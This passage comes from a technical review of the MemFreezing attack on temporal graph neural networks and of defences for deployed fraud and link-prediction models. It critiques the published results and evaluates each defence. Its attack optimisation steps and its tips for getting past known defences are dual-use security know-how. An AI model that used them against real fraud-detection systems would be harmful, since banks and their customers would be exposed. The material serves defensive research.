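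3. **Make the group hold together.** For a victim $u$ with supporters $k$, the attack minimises

$$L^{\text{freeze}}_u=\sum_{k}\Big(\mathrm{MSE}(s_k^*,s_k^+)+\mathrm{MSE}(s_u^+,s_k^+)\Big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference and a plus sign marks a memory after the next update. The first term keeps the supporters near their own frozen states, and the second keeps the victim and its supporters alike.

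4. **Prepare for unknown neighbours.** The attacker copies the memories of up to ten recent neighbours and adds random noise, which stands in for future contacts that resemble past ones. The attacker also adds neighbours with all-zero memories to represent brand-new nodes. The attack then minimises

$$L^{\text{prop}}_u=\sum_{j}\mathrm{MSE}\big(s_u,\ \mathrm{mem}(m_{uj},s_j)\big)$$

over these simulated neighbours $j$, where $m_{uj}$ is the message from the victim. A low value means that a neighbour's memory becomes similar to the victim's after they interact. Gradient descent on the sum of the two losses gives a target memory $\hat s_u$.

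5. **Solve for the fake event.** The attacker can't write $\hat s_u$ into the model directly, so the attack looks for event features $e$ that make the model do it:

$$\min_{e}\ \mathrm{MSE}\Big(\mathrm{mem}\big(\bar m_u(e),s_u\big),\ \hat s_u\Big)$$

Here $\bar m_u(e)$ combines the fake message with any others waiting for the victim. Each victim receives one such event from a fake node.

Copying past neighbours works because nodes on Wikipedia tend to resemble their contacts. In an unattacked TGN, neighbouring nodes had an average cosine similarity of 0.87. Dai and colleagues also tested the attack on an artificial future in which the victims met nodes with random memories, and it still froze those neighbours, though less completely. Simulating random neighbours in step 4 worked better than copying past ones in that artificial future, but worse on the real data.

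### Main results

The table shows link prediction accuracy with a budget of 5 percent of the nodes. "Reddit links" is a network of hyperlinks between Reddit communities. TDGIA was usually the strongest static attack at step 0.

| Data and victim model | No attack | TDGIA, step 0 | TDGIA, step 50 | MemFreezing, step 0 | MemFreezing, step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, TGN | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
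| Wikipedia, JODIE | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia, DyRep | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Wikipedia, ROLAND | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Reddit, TGN | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Reddit, JODIE | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Reddit, DyRep | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Reddit, ROLAND | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Reddit links, TGN | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
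| Reddit links, JODIE | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Reddit links, DyRep | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Reddit links, ROLAND | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

By step 50, MemFreezing had lowered accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for TDGIA. In ten of the twelve rows, accuracy was lower at step 50 than at step 0. TGN on Reddit instead recovered from 0.75 to 0.80. JODIE, whose time decay gives it some information beyond the memory, lost less accuracy than TGN on all three datasets.

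Dai and colleagues also report results for a second network of Reddit links, taken from post titles. At the 5 percent budget, every score under attack is identical to the corresponding score in the last four rows above, although the normal accuracies differ. This looks like a copying error, so those results add no evidence. At a 1 percent budget, the scores for the same network are different, and TGN fell from 0.93 to 0.80 by step 50.

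### What accumulated accuracy hides

All these scores are accumulated accuracies, so the score at step 50 pools every prediction since the attack. An attack that lowered accuracy from 0.93 to 0.77 at step 0 and then stopped working would lower the score at step 50 by only about 0.003. The measure therefore can't show whether a static attack wore off after one step or five.

It can also hide how bad the later predictions were. If every step contains the same number of predictions, the average accuracy over steps 26 to 50 is

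$$\bar a_{26\text{–}50}=\frac{51A_{50}-26A_{25}}{25}$$

where $A_{25}$ and $A_{50}$ are the accumulated accuracies at steps 25 and 50. The next table applies this calculation, and the matching one for steps 1 to 25, to the TGN results on Wikipedia. Rounding in the published scores could shift the last column by about 0.015 either way.

| Attack | Step 0 | Steps 1 to 25 | Steps 26 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
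| TDGIA, 5% of nodes | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| MemFreezing, 5% of nodes | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| MemFreezing, 1% of nodes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

At the 5 percent budget, the damage was worse than the headline score of 0.75 suggests, because that score includes the better predictions made soon after the attack. At 1 percent, the published scores are 0.90 at step 0, 0.80 at step 25 and 0.85 at step 50. TGN had nearly recovered by the later steps, even though a score of 0.85 looks like lasting damage.

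That apparent recovery depends on the score of 0.80 at step 25, which is the same for both budgets. Three of the four Reddit scores at step 25 also match across the two budgets. The matches could be coincidences or the result of a copying error. Separate accuracy figures for each step would settle the question.

### Budget, graph size and timing

Across the same twelve combinations of model and dataset, the 1 percent budget lowered accuracy by about 9 points at step 50, and the 5 percent budget lowered it by 12. On Wikipedia, 1 percent is only about 92 victim nodes. These are the busiest nodes in the graph, so many later predictions involve one of them directly, even if the frozen state doesn't spread.

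Dai and colleagues injected the fake events at eight points, from 10 to 80 percent of the way through the test data, and the damage over the next 50 steps was similar each time. They also tried four smaller injections, five steps apart. The effects of the static attacks faded between injections, whereas MemFreezing's built up.

Dai and colleagues don't say how many events are in a step, so it is unclear how long 50 steps last. In one experiment they call the steps batches. If each batch has 200 events, as in the original TGN experiments, 50 steps cover about 10,000 Wikipedia edits, or roughly two days. The experiments therefore don't show whether the damage would last for weeks.

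The length of a step matters even more for the largest test, on messages among 1.14 million Wikipedia users. With the 5 percent budget, TGN's accuracy fell immediately from 0.97 to 0.86 and was 0.84 at step 50. With the 1 percent budget, it was 0.91 at step 50. But 5 percent of this graph is about 57,000 victims, and each gets its own fake event. If 50 steps contain 10,000 real events, the fake events outnumber the real ones by more than five to one. The real events could update at most 20,000 nodes, so many of the victims' memories may never have received an update that could undo the attack.

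The attack also affected node classification on Wikipedia, where the model predicts bans. At the 5 percent budget, accumulated AUC at step 50 fell from 0.90 to 0.80 for TGN, from 0.89 to 0.77 for DyRep and from 0.88 to 0.85 for JODIE. These figures may rest on very few cases, because 10,000 edits in this dataset would contain only about 14 bans. A few changed rankings could therefore move the AUC noticeably.

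### Does the frozen state spread?

Dai and colleagues tracked the memories of 100 victim nodes in TGN on Wikipedia. They compared each victim's memory just after the attack with its later memories and with those of nearby nodes. The victims' later memories kept a cosine similarity above 0.92 to the post-attack memory for more than ten steps. Direct neighbours' similarity to the victim's post-attack memory rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.88 after 15, and that of nodes two hops away rose from 0.24 to 0.84.

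The growing resemblance to a memory the attacker chose is better evidence than the similarity of 0.88 itself, because neighbours on Wikipedia already resemble each other. In the unattacked model, a node's memory soon stopped resembling its starting value.

Two ablations, each removing part of the attack, suggest that the freezing loss helps keep the victims' memories close to the injected state. Without the term that pulls supporters towards their ideal frozen states, the victims' memories drifted further from the injected state. Without any of the freezing loss, they drifted even faster. The victims' neighbours still became more like them, which suggests that the propagation loss works separately.

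In a further test, the attack's objective also rewarded immediate prediction errors. This made the first batch of predictions worse, but the memories recovered sooner and later predictions were less affected. An attacker may therefore have to choose between greater immediate damage and longer-lasting damage.

Dai and colleagues also report that the number of "affected" nodes grew over time, and that choosing well-connected victims nearly doubled it. They count a node as affected if it is connected to a victim, whether or not its predictions get worse, so the count rises partly because the graph grows. They also found that accuracy fell for these nodes, which is stronger evidence of harm.

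### Other models and hidden weights

Freezing depends on the model's update function, so an attack computed on one model may fail on another. Besides the surrogate described earlier, which had 80 percent of the victim's training data, Dai and colleagues tested one with 60 percent. With TGN on Wikipedia, accuracy at step 50 was 0.87 under the attack from the 60 percent surrogate, compared with 0.84 under the attack from the 80 percent surrogate.

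Across four models on Wikipedia and Reddit, accuracy fell by an average of 13 points when the attack used the victim's real weights, 6 points with the better surrogate and 4 points with the weaker one. Using a surrogate thus cut the attack's effect by more than half, even though the surrogates probably shared the victim's starting weights. With a surrogate, the victims' memories still had a similarity above 0.8 to the injected state after 15 updates.

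In a harder test, Dai and colleagues optimised a single fake message against three models at once and then used it on various victim models. It still disrupted predictions, but did less damage than an attack that used the victim's real weights.

They also replaced the GRU in TGN with a long short-term memory unit, which keeps two internal states for each node, both of which the attacker has to freeze. Accuracy still fell by an average of 8 percent by step 100, but neighbours reached a similarity of only about 0.6 to the victims, compared with more than 0.8 with the GRU. The change of memory unit therefore reduced the spread of the attack but did not stop it.

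### Missing comparisons

FakeNode, one of the three static attacks, attaches the same number of fake nodes to the same victims as MemFreezing, and its damage fades, so the presence of fake events can't by itself explain why MemFreezing's damage lasts. But none of the static attacks was designed to do lasting damage, so they are easy to beat on later predictions.

Online TD-PGD, the attack by Sharma and colleagues that edits each snapshot as it arrives, would have been a harder test. It was designed for snapshot models, so Dai and colleagues could have run it against ROLAND. Comparing it with MemFreezing under the same total budget would show whether one lasting injection does more harm than a series of short-lived edits.

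The experiments also lack a random baseline, such as fake events with random features sent to the same victims. This matters because random edges did much of the damage that carefully chosen ones did in earlier poisoning studies. The main results are also single scores, with no range across repeated runs. Under FakeNode, TGN's accuracy at step 50 is 0.94, slightly above its normal 0.93, so differences of about a point probably mean little. MemFreezing's largest effects are much larger than that.

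### Would an operator notice?

The evidence that the attack is hard to detect is weak. Dai and colleagues compared the average and spread of each fake message's features with those of real messages, which is a poor test for the reasons given earlier. In their tests, the attack also worked against a filter based on GNNGuard, a defence that discards messages between dissimilar nodes. But MemFreezing is designed to make neighbours similar, so such a filter may well keep its messages.

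Dai and colleagues argue that looking for stable memories wouldn't help either, because more than 70 percent of TGN's memory updates on Wikipedia change little even without an attack. Stable memories are also common in the RAFT results. When Dai and colleagues trained TGN on questions and answers from Stack Overflow, both nodes had stable memories in 64 percent of interactions, and on a database of world events, they did in 99 percent. A detector that looked for stable memories would flag most interactions in both datasets.

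MemFreezing moves its victims, the busiest nodes in the graph, towards similar states in a single step. An operator could look for this sudden convergence of hundreds of busy accounts, which might stand out even where individual stable memories don't. Dai and colleagues didn't test a detector of this kind.

### Follow-up work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of MemFreezing by early December 2026. Two later attacks, HIA (Jeon and colleagues) and LoReTTA (Pal and colleagues), also target TGN and JODIE, but both alter the data before training. Neither tests how long an injection lasts in a deployed model's memory.

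Liu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs*, mention MemFreezing among poisoning attacks but don't rerun it. Their own attack distorts statistics, such as how many connections a person has, that a server estimates from users' deliberately noisy reports. The attacker controls fake users and decides how many to use at each time step. Concentrating them in one snapshot has a strong short-term effect but is easier to detect, while spreading them too thinly weakens the attack. MemFreezing would let an attacker avoid this choice if the effect of a single injection lasts, but so far the evidence for that comes from one research group.

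## Which defences help a model that is already deployed?

An operator can replace a vulnerable model with one trained to resist attacks, or keep the model and screen the events and memories it uses. Retraining leaves the current model exposed until the new one is ready. Screening can start sooner, but on a payment platform it must check each event within milliseconds. Researchers have tested few defences of either kind against evasion attacks on TGNNs. Most of the direct evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who tested several against their own attack, MemFreezing, which pushes node memories into a state that later events barely change.

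### Adversarial training and Lipschitz regularisation

Adversarial training means attacking a model while it learns. Dai and colleagues altered the node memories during training, following a standard scheme:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(s+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner step finds the small change $\delta$ to the memories $s$ that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss despite that change.

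Lipschitz regularisation instead penalises a model during training for reacting strongly to small changes in its input. The penalty is an estimate of

$$L=\sup_{\Delta}\frac{\lVert f(x+\Delta)-f(x)\rVert_2^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2}$$

which is the largest change in output, relative to the change $\Delta$ that caused it.

Neither adversarial training nor Lipschitz regularisation stopped MemFreezing, and both made TGN less accurate without an attack. On Wikipedia, its clean accuracy fell from 93 percent to 90 percent with adversarial training and to 88 percent with Lipschitz regularisation. Even with these defences, MemFreezing reduced accumulated accuracy by more than 10 percent on average by step 50. An undefended TGN lost 8 points at the 1 percent budget and 18 at the 5 percent budget, or 13 on average. The defences may have prevented only about as much accuracy loss under attack as they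 caused without one.

Adversarial training of this kind teaches a model to predict correctly from a memory that is slightly wrong at one moment. MemFreezing does most of its harm later, through memories that no longer take in new information. Training against that would have to inject a fake event, process many later events and then penalise the resulting errors. This would take far more computation, because the gradients would have to pass through every update in between.

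Making a model less responsive can also delay its detection of real fraud, as the toy bank model shows. Suppose the bank gives the old memory a weight of 0.9 and the new event a weight of 0.1, instead of one half each. A flagged account with a memory of 0.8 now needs five harmless events to lose its flag, instead of one. But if a thief takes over an honest account with a memory of 0.1, the bank now flags it only after the sixth suspicious payment, instead of the first.

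Some researchers build resistance into the architecture. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) present *DG-Mamba*, a snapshot model that learns new weights for the edges within and between snapshots. Its training objective includes a term that favours relevant over redundant structure. They report that it outperformed 12 other methods under adversarial attack, but an operator would have to train and deploy a new model to use it.

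### T-SHIELD

Lee and colleagues designed T-SHIELD for training on data that may contain fake edges, such as those added by their poisoning attack, T-SPEAR. A link classifier trained alongside the TGNN scores each edge's plausibility, and T-SHIELD leaves out edges that score below a threshold. The threshold starts low because early scores are unreliable, then rises during training.

T-SHIELD also discourages sudden changes in node embeddings, by adding a smoothness term to the loss:

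$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tmp}}=-\sum_{(u,v,t)}\ \sum_{i\in\{u,v\}} e^{-0.01\,(t-t_i^-)}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(h_i(t),\,h_i(t_i^-)\big)$$

Here $h_i(t)$ is the embedding of node $i$ at the current event, $t_i^-$ is the time of its previous event, and sim is cosine similarity. The exponential gives more weight to changes over short periods.

Under T-SPEAR, T-SHIELD improved on plain TGN by an average of 11.2 percent over three datasets and three budgets, although the abstract describes the gain as "up to 11.2%". The largest gain was on Wikipedia, where T-SHIELD raised MRR from 60.0 to 76.1 with a budget of 30 percent. Filtering alone gave an average gain of 11.0 percent, so the smoothness term added little.

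These gains don't measure protection against evasion, because Lee and colleagues put fake edges in the training, validation and test data. T-SHIELD may have helped by producing better weights, by keeping fake edges out of the later history, or both. The test also favoured the defence, because T-SPEAR adds the edges that a TGN scores as least plausible and T-SHIELD removes edges with low plausibility scores. Against random fake edges, the average gain was 5.3 percent.

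T-SHIELD failed badly against LoReTTA, a poisoning attack that doesn't use such scores. Pal and colleagues report that with T-SHIELD, TGN's MRR on Wikipedia was between 9.6 and 11.4, depending on the version of the attack, compared with 80.5 for a TGN trained on clean data. On UCI, a message network, it was between 5.5 and 6.1. Random guessing among 101 candidates gives about 5.1. These results suggest that the filter removed so many genuine edges that the model learned very little.

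The edge filter could be used without retraining, because a deployed link prediction model can score each new event and keep implausible ones from updating its memory. This might block crude injections, but new customers and unusual purchases would also score poorly. In fraud detection, an implausible payment may be the best evidence that someone has stolen an account, and the filter would keep it out of the account's memory.

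The smoothness term looks less useful against MemFreezing. It might make the first sudden change in a node's embedding harder to cause, but once the node is frozen, its embedding hardly changes and so satisfies the term almost perfectly. No published work seems to test either part of T-SHIELD against MemFreezing.

### Filtering by similarity

Dai and colleagues adapted GNNGuard, a similarity-based defence for static graphs, to live data. Their version ranks each node's neighbours by cosine similarity and discards messages from the least similar half. The table shows accuracy without and with this filter. The last two columns give accumulated accuracy 50 steps after a MemFreezing attack.

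| Data and victim model | No attack | 1% budget | 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, TGN | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.76 |
| Wikipedia, ROLAND | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.84 → 0.82 |
| Reddit, TGN | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.83 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| Reddit, ROLAND | 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.83 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.83 |

At the 1 percent budget, the filter lowered accuracy in all four cases. At the 5 percent budget, it raised accuracy slightly in two cases, lowered it in one and made no difference in the fourth.

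The filter may have done little against MemFreezing partly because that attack makes neighbours resemble each other, but it also did little against FakeNode, a static attack without that aim. Immediately after a 5 percent FakeNode attack, TGN's accuracy with the filter was 0.82 on both Wikipedia and Reddit, compared with 0.81 on Wikipedia and 0.84 on Reddit without it.

The filter always discards half the neighbours, even when none of them is fake. It also can't repair a victim whose own memory has already changed.

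### Anomaly detection and graph cleaning

An anomaly detector works outside the model, so an operator can add one without changing the weights. Evidence on how well detectors work against these attacks is still limited. Detectors found few signs of TD-PGD's edits to snapshots and missed most of LoReTTA's fake edges. Dai and colleagues did not test a detector against MemFreezing.

False alarms are a serious problem at scale. Ant Group's payment graph receives about a billion events a day, so a detector that wrongly flagged one event in a thousand would produce about a million false alarms daily. A bank could reduce the harm by letting a flagged payment go through but keeping it out of the model's memory until a slower check finishes. The memory would then lack some genuine recent events, and the delay might help a fraudster who acts quickly.

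Several newer methods clean a static graph or correct the predictions made from it:

- Luo, Sun and Yuan (2025), in *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification*, train a diffusion model on clean graphs and use it to remove suspicious structure from an altered one.
- Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, presents RobustCRF, which adjusts a trained model's predictions so that similar graphs get similar answers. It works at prediction time and needs no retraining.
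- Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, score each edge by how much its removal changes an estimate of the model's test error, then delete the edges with the highest scores.

The third method is "training-free" in that it computes its scores without training. But in the experiments, Jia and colleagues altered the graphs before the models trained on them, so the results concern poisoning. For each edge it scores, the method also recomputes and inverts a matrix covering every pair of nodes, which would be far too slow for a live payment stream.

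### Memory resets

Resetting a node's memory removes anything an attacker has put there, along with everything the model has stored about the node's past. Dai and colleagues tried resetting memories at random during updates and resetting them every 25 steps. Both gave limited protection and could lower accuracy on clean data.

Random resets may even help MemFreezing. If a reset sets a node's memory to zero, the node looks just like the new nodes that the attack simulates in advance, and its frozen neighbours can freeze it again.

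Resetting every node at once would avoid this, but it would also erase all of the model's stored history. The operator could rebuild that history by replaying the event log without the fake events, but only if the operator can identify them.

Freezing node memory does not apply to a model that has none, such as the Ant Group system that Zhou and colleagues describe. A fake payment can still mislead such a model while the payment remains in its graph.

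### Does time decay protect JODIE?

JODIE scales a node's memory by how long the node has been inactive. Dai and colleagues argue that this makes JODIE more resistant to MemFreezing, because the attack can't easily distort the time since a node's last event. For example, a Wikipedia user who returns after a long absence is less likely to be banned, whatever the memory contains.

DyRep provides the most useful comparison. In these experiments, it uses the memory $s_i$ directly for prediction, while JODIE first multiplies it by a decay factor $\delta(t)$:

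$$h_i^{\text{DyRep}}=s_i,\qquad h_i^{\text{JODIE}}=\delta(t)\,s_i$$

The table shows how much accuracy each model had lost by step 50 at the 5 percent budget, except in the last row, which gives the loss in AUC.

| Task | JODIE | DyRep | TGN | ROLAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link prediction, Wikipedia | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Link prediction, Reddit | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Link prediction, links between Reddit communities | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
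| Average for link prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Predicting bans, Wikipedia | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

JODIE and DyRep lost the same amount on average in link prediction, so these results don't show that time decay helps there. The Reddit figures are also doubtful, because each model's accuracy was the same at the 1 and 5 percent budgets (0.84 for JODIE and 0.91 for DyRep), which may be a copying error.

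JODIE did hold up much better at predicting bans, the task Dai and colleagues mainly base their argument on. But as noted earlier, the test may have included only about 14 bans. JODIE and DyRep also update their memories differently, so decay may not explain the gap. A fairer test would be to train JODIE with and without decay and attack both versions.

Memory decay would probably give little protection in link prediction. MemFreezing targets the busiest nodes, which are rarely inactive for long, so their memories have little time to decay. Multiplying a frozen memory by a single number also changes its size but not its direction.

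Dai and colleagues propose a more flexible defence, in which the model relies less on memories that look suspicious and more on current information. They have not tested it. It would need a reliable way to recognise suspicious memories, which is hard when stable memories are common even without an attack.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular prediction:

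$$f(H')=f(H)\quad\text{for every } H'\in\mathcal{B}_r(H)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_r(H)$ is the set of all histories the attacker can produce with at most $r$ changes. A certificate covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas an experiment can only show that the tested attacks failed.

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) introduced the first robustness certificates for graph neural networks, covering changes to node attributes in static graphs. The method proved only a few nodes robust and showed that many others were vulnerable even at small perturbation budgets. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) extended these guarantees to edge changes, with separate limits on the number of changes at each node and across the whole graph.

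Later methods are faster or cover more cases. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) computes a region that contains every output the attacker could cause by changing node features. If every output in the region gives the same answer, the prediction is safe from those changes.

Another approach is to take a majority vote among several models. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a graph's edges into groups and trains a separate model on each. Adding or deleting an edge affects only one group, so it can change only one vote. If 60 models vote "honest" and 40 vote "fraud", any nine edge changes can narrow the vote to 51 to 49 at most, so the verdict stays the same. It also survives ten changes if ties go to "honest". *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks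 against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) also uses voting, and protects the explanation of a prediction as well as the prediction.

Gosch and colleagues say that certificates against test-time attacks have advanced significantly, while those against poisoning have lagged behind. The certificates described here are all for static graphs, and there may not yet be one for TGNNs.

The toy bank model shows why timing makes certificates harder to obtain. A single harmless event halves an account's memory, which can never exceed 1, so it always brings the memory down to 0.5 or less. The bank therefore can't certify any flag against an attacker who can add one event just before the check. With the slower rule, which keeps 90 percent of the old memory, a flag survives $r$ harmless events if

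$$0.9^{\,r}\times\text{memory}>0.5$$

An account with a memory of 0.8 is then safe against four such events but not five.

In a real TGNN, the proof would also have to track the possible memories through every later event, because each interaction could pass some of the uncertainty to another node. The gate in a GRU also depends on the memory, so the model might respond differently to the next event for each possible memory. A certificate would have to be recomputed as new events arrived.

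Voting could in principle avoid much of this. The bank would assign each event to one of 100 streams, using only the event's own details, and run a separate model with its own memories on each stream. A fake event could then corrupt only one stream and change one vote, however long the damage lasted.

The main difficulty is that each model would see only about 1 percent of the events. Gosch and colleagues met a similar problem on Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers. Dividing the edges into more than 50 groups left almost no connections within each group. Dividing the labels into 80 groups cut accuracy from 79 percent for a single model to about 40 percent. They improved the results by adding predicted labels and edges to each group.

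If memories last, the budget would also have to cover a long period. A vote among 100 models cannot guarantee safety against more than 50 changes, and an attacker could make more than 50 small payments over several months.

### Attackers who know the defence

Many defences look for a property that separates fake edges from real ones. As *GPromptShield* (2026) explains, an attacker who knows the property can add it as a constraint. Against a similarity filter with threshold $\tau$, for example, the attacker would solve

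$$\max_{H'\in\mathcal{B}(H)}\ell\big(f(H'),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{sim}(u,v)\ge\tau\ \text{for every added event } (u,v)$$

Every fake event then passes the filter. The filter still helps if the constraint leaves only weak attacks. Testing this requires an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), by Mujkanovic and colleagues, tested seven popular defences for static graphs in this way. Each was less robust to both evasion and poisoning than its published results had suggested, and some did worse than an undefended graph network. The paper also recommends using the altered graphs from these attacks as a basic test for new defences. Passing that test would not be enough to show that a new defence is robust, since breaking it may take a new attack.

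Defences did better in a much larger study of static graphs, but under easier conditions. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) compared seven attacks and eight defences on six datasets, in more than 453,000 training runs. GNNGuard was the best defence on three networks where linked nodes tend to share a label. Attackers who could change one edge succeeded against it, on average, 5.0 percent of the time in evasion and 5.9 percent in poisoning. On Cora, one of these networks, the best evasion attack succeeded 32 percent of the time against an undefended model and 8 percent against GNNGuard.

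How well a defence worked against poisoning did not reliably predict how well it worked against evasion. On the same three networks, defences reduced the average success rate of Nettack, a widely used attack, from 53.6 to 23.6 percent in poisoning, but only from 49.1 to 32.2 percent in evasion. RUNG, the best defence on two networks where linked nodes often have different labels, did better against evasion than against poisoning when attacks could change only one edge. These attacks succeeded less than 3 percent of the time in evasion and between 6 and 21 percent in poisoning.

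GNNGuard's good score on one of those two networks is misleading. GNNGuard deleted every edge, so no attack on the edges could succeed, but the model could no longer use the graph at all.

Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out attacks designed to get round a particular defence, but they recomputed one attack, PR-BCD, against the defended models and found only marginal differences. A simple method that picks edges using node degrees and features, without gradients or a surrogate model, was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests against defended models. This suggests that more sophisticated attacks lose much of their advantage when they are not designed with the defence in mind.

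The study also found that nodes with few connections were much easier to attack than well-connected ones, and suggests protecting the less connected nodes first. Doing so would not stop MemFreezing, which targets the busiest nodes.

MemFreezing succeeded against the similarity filter without being designed to evade it, so an adaptive version could do at least as much damage. Defences that have not yet faced an adaptive attack need to be tested against one designed for how they work. For example, an attacker who knew about T-SHIELD could choose fake events that score just above its threshold, and an attacker who knew that a bank reset its model's memories every 25 steps could inject new events just after each reset.
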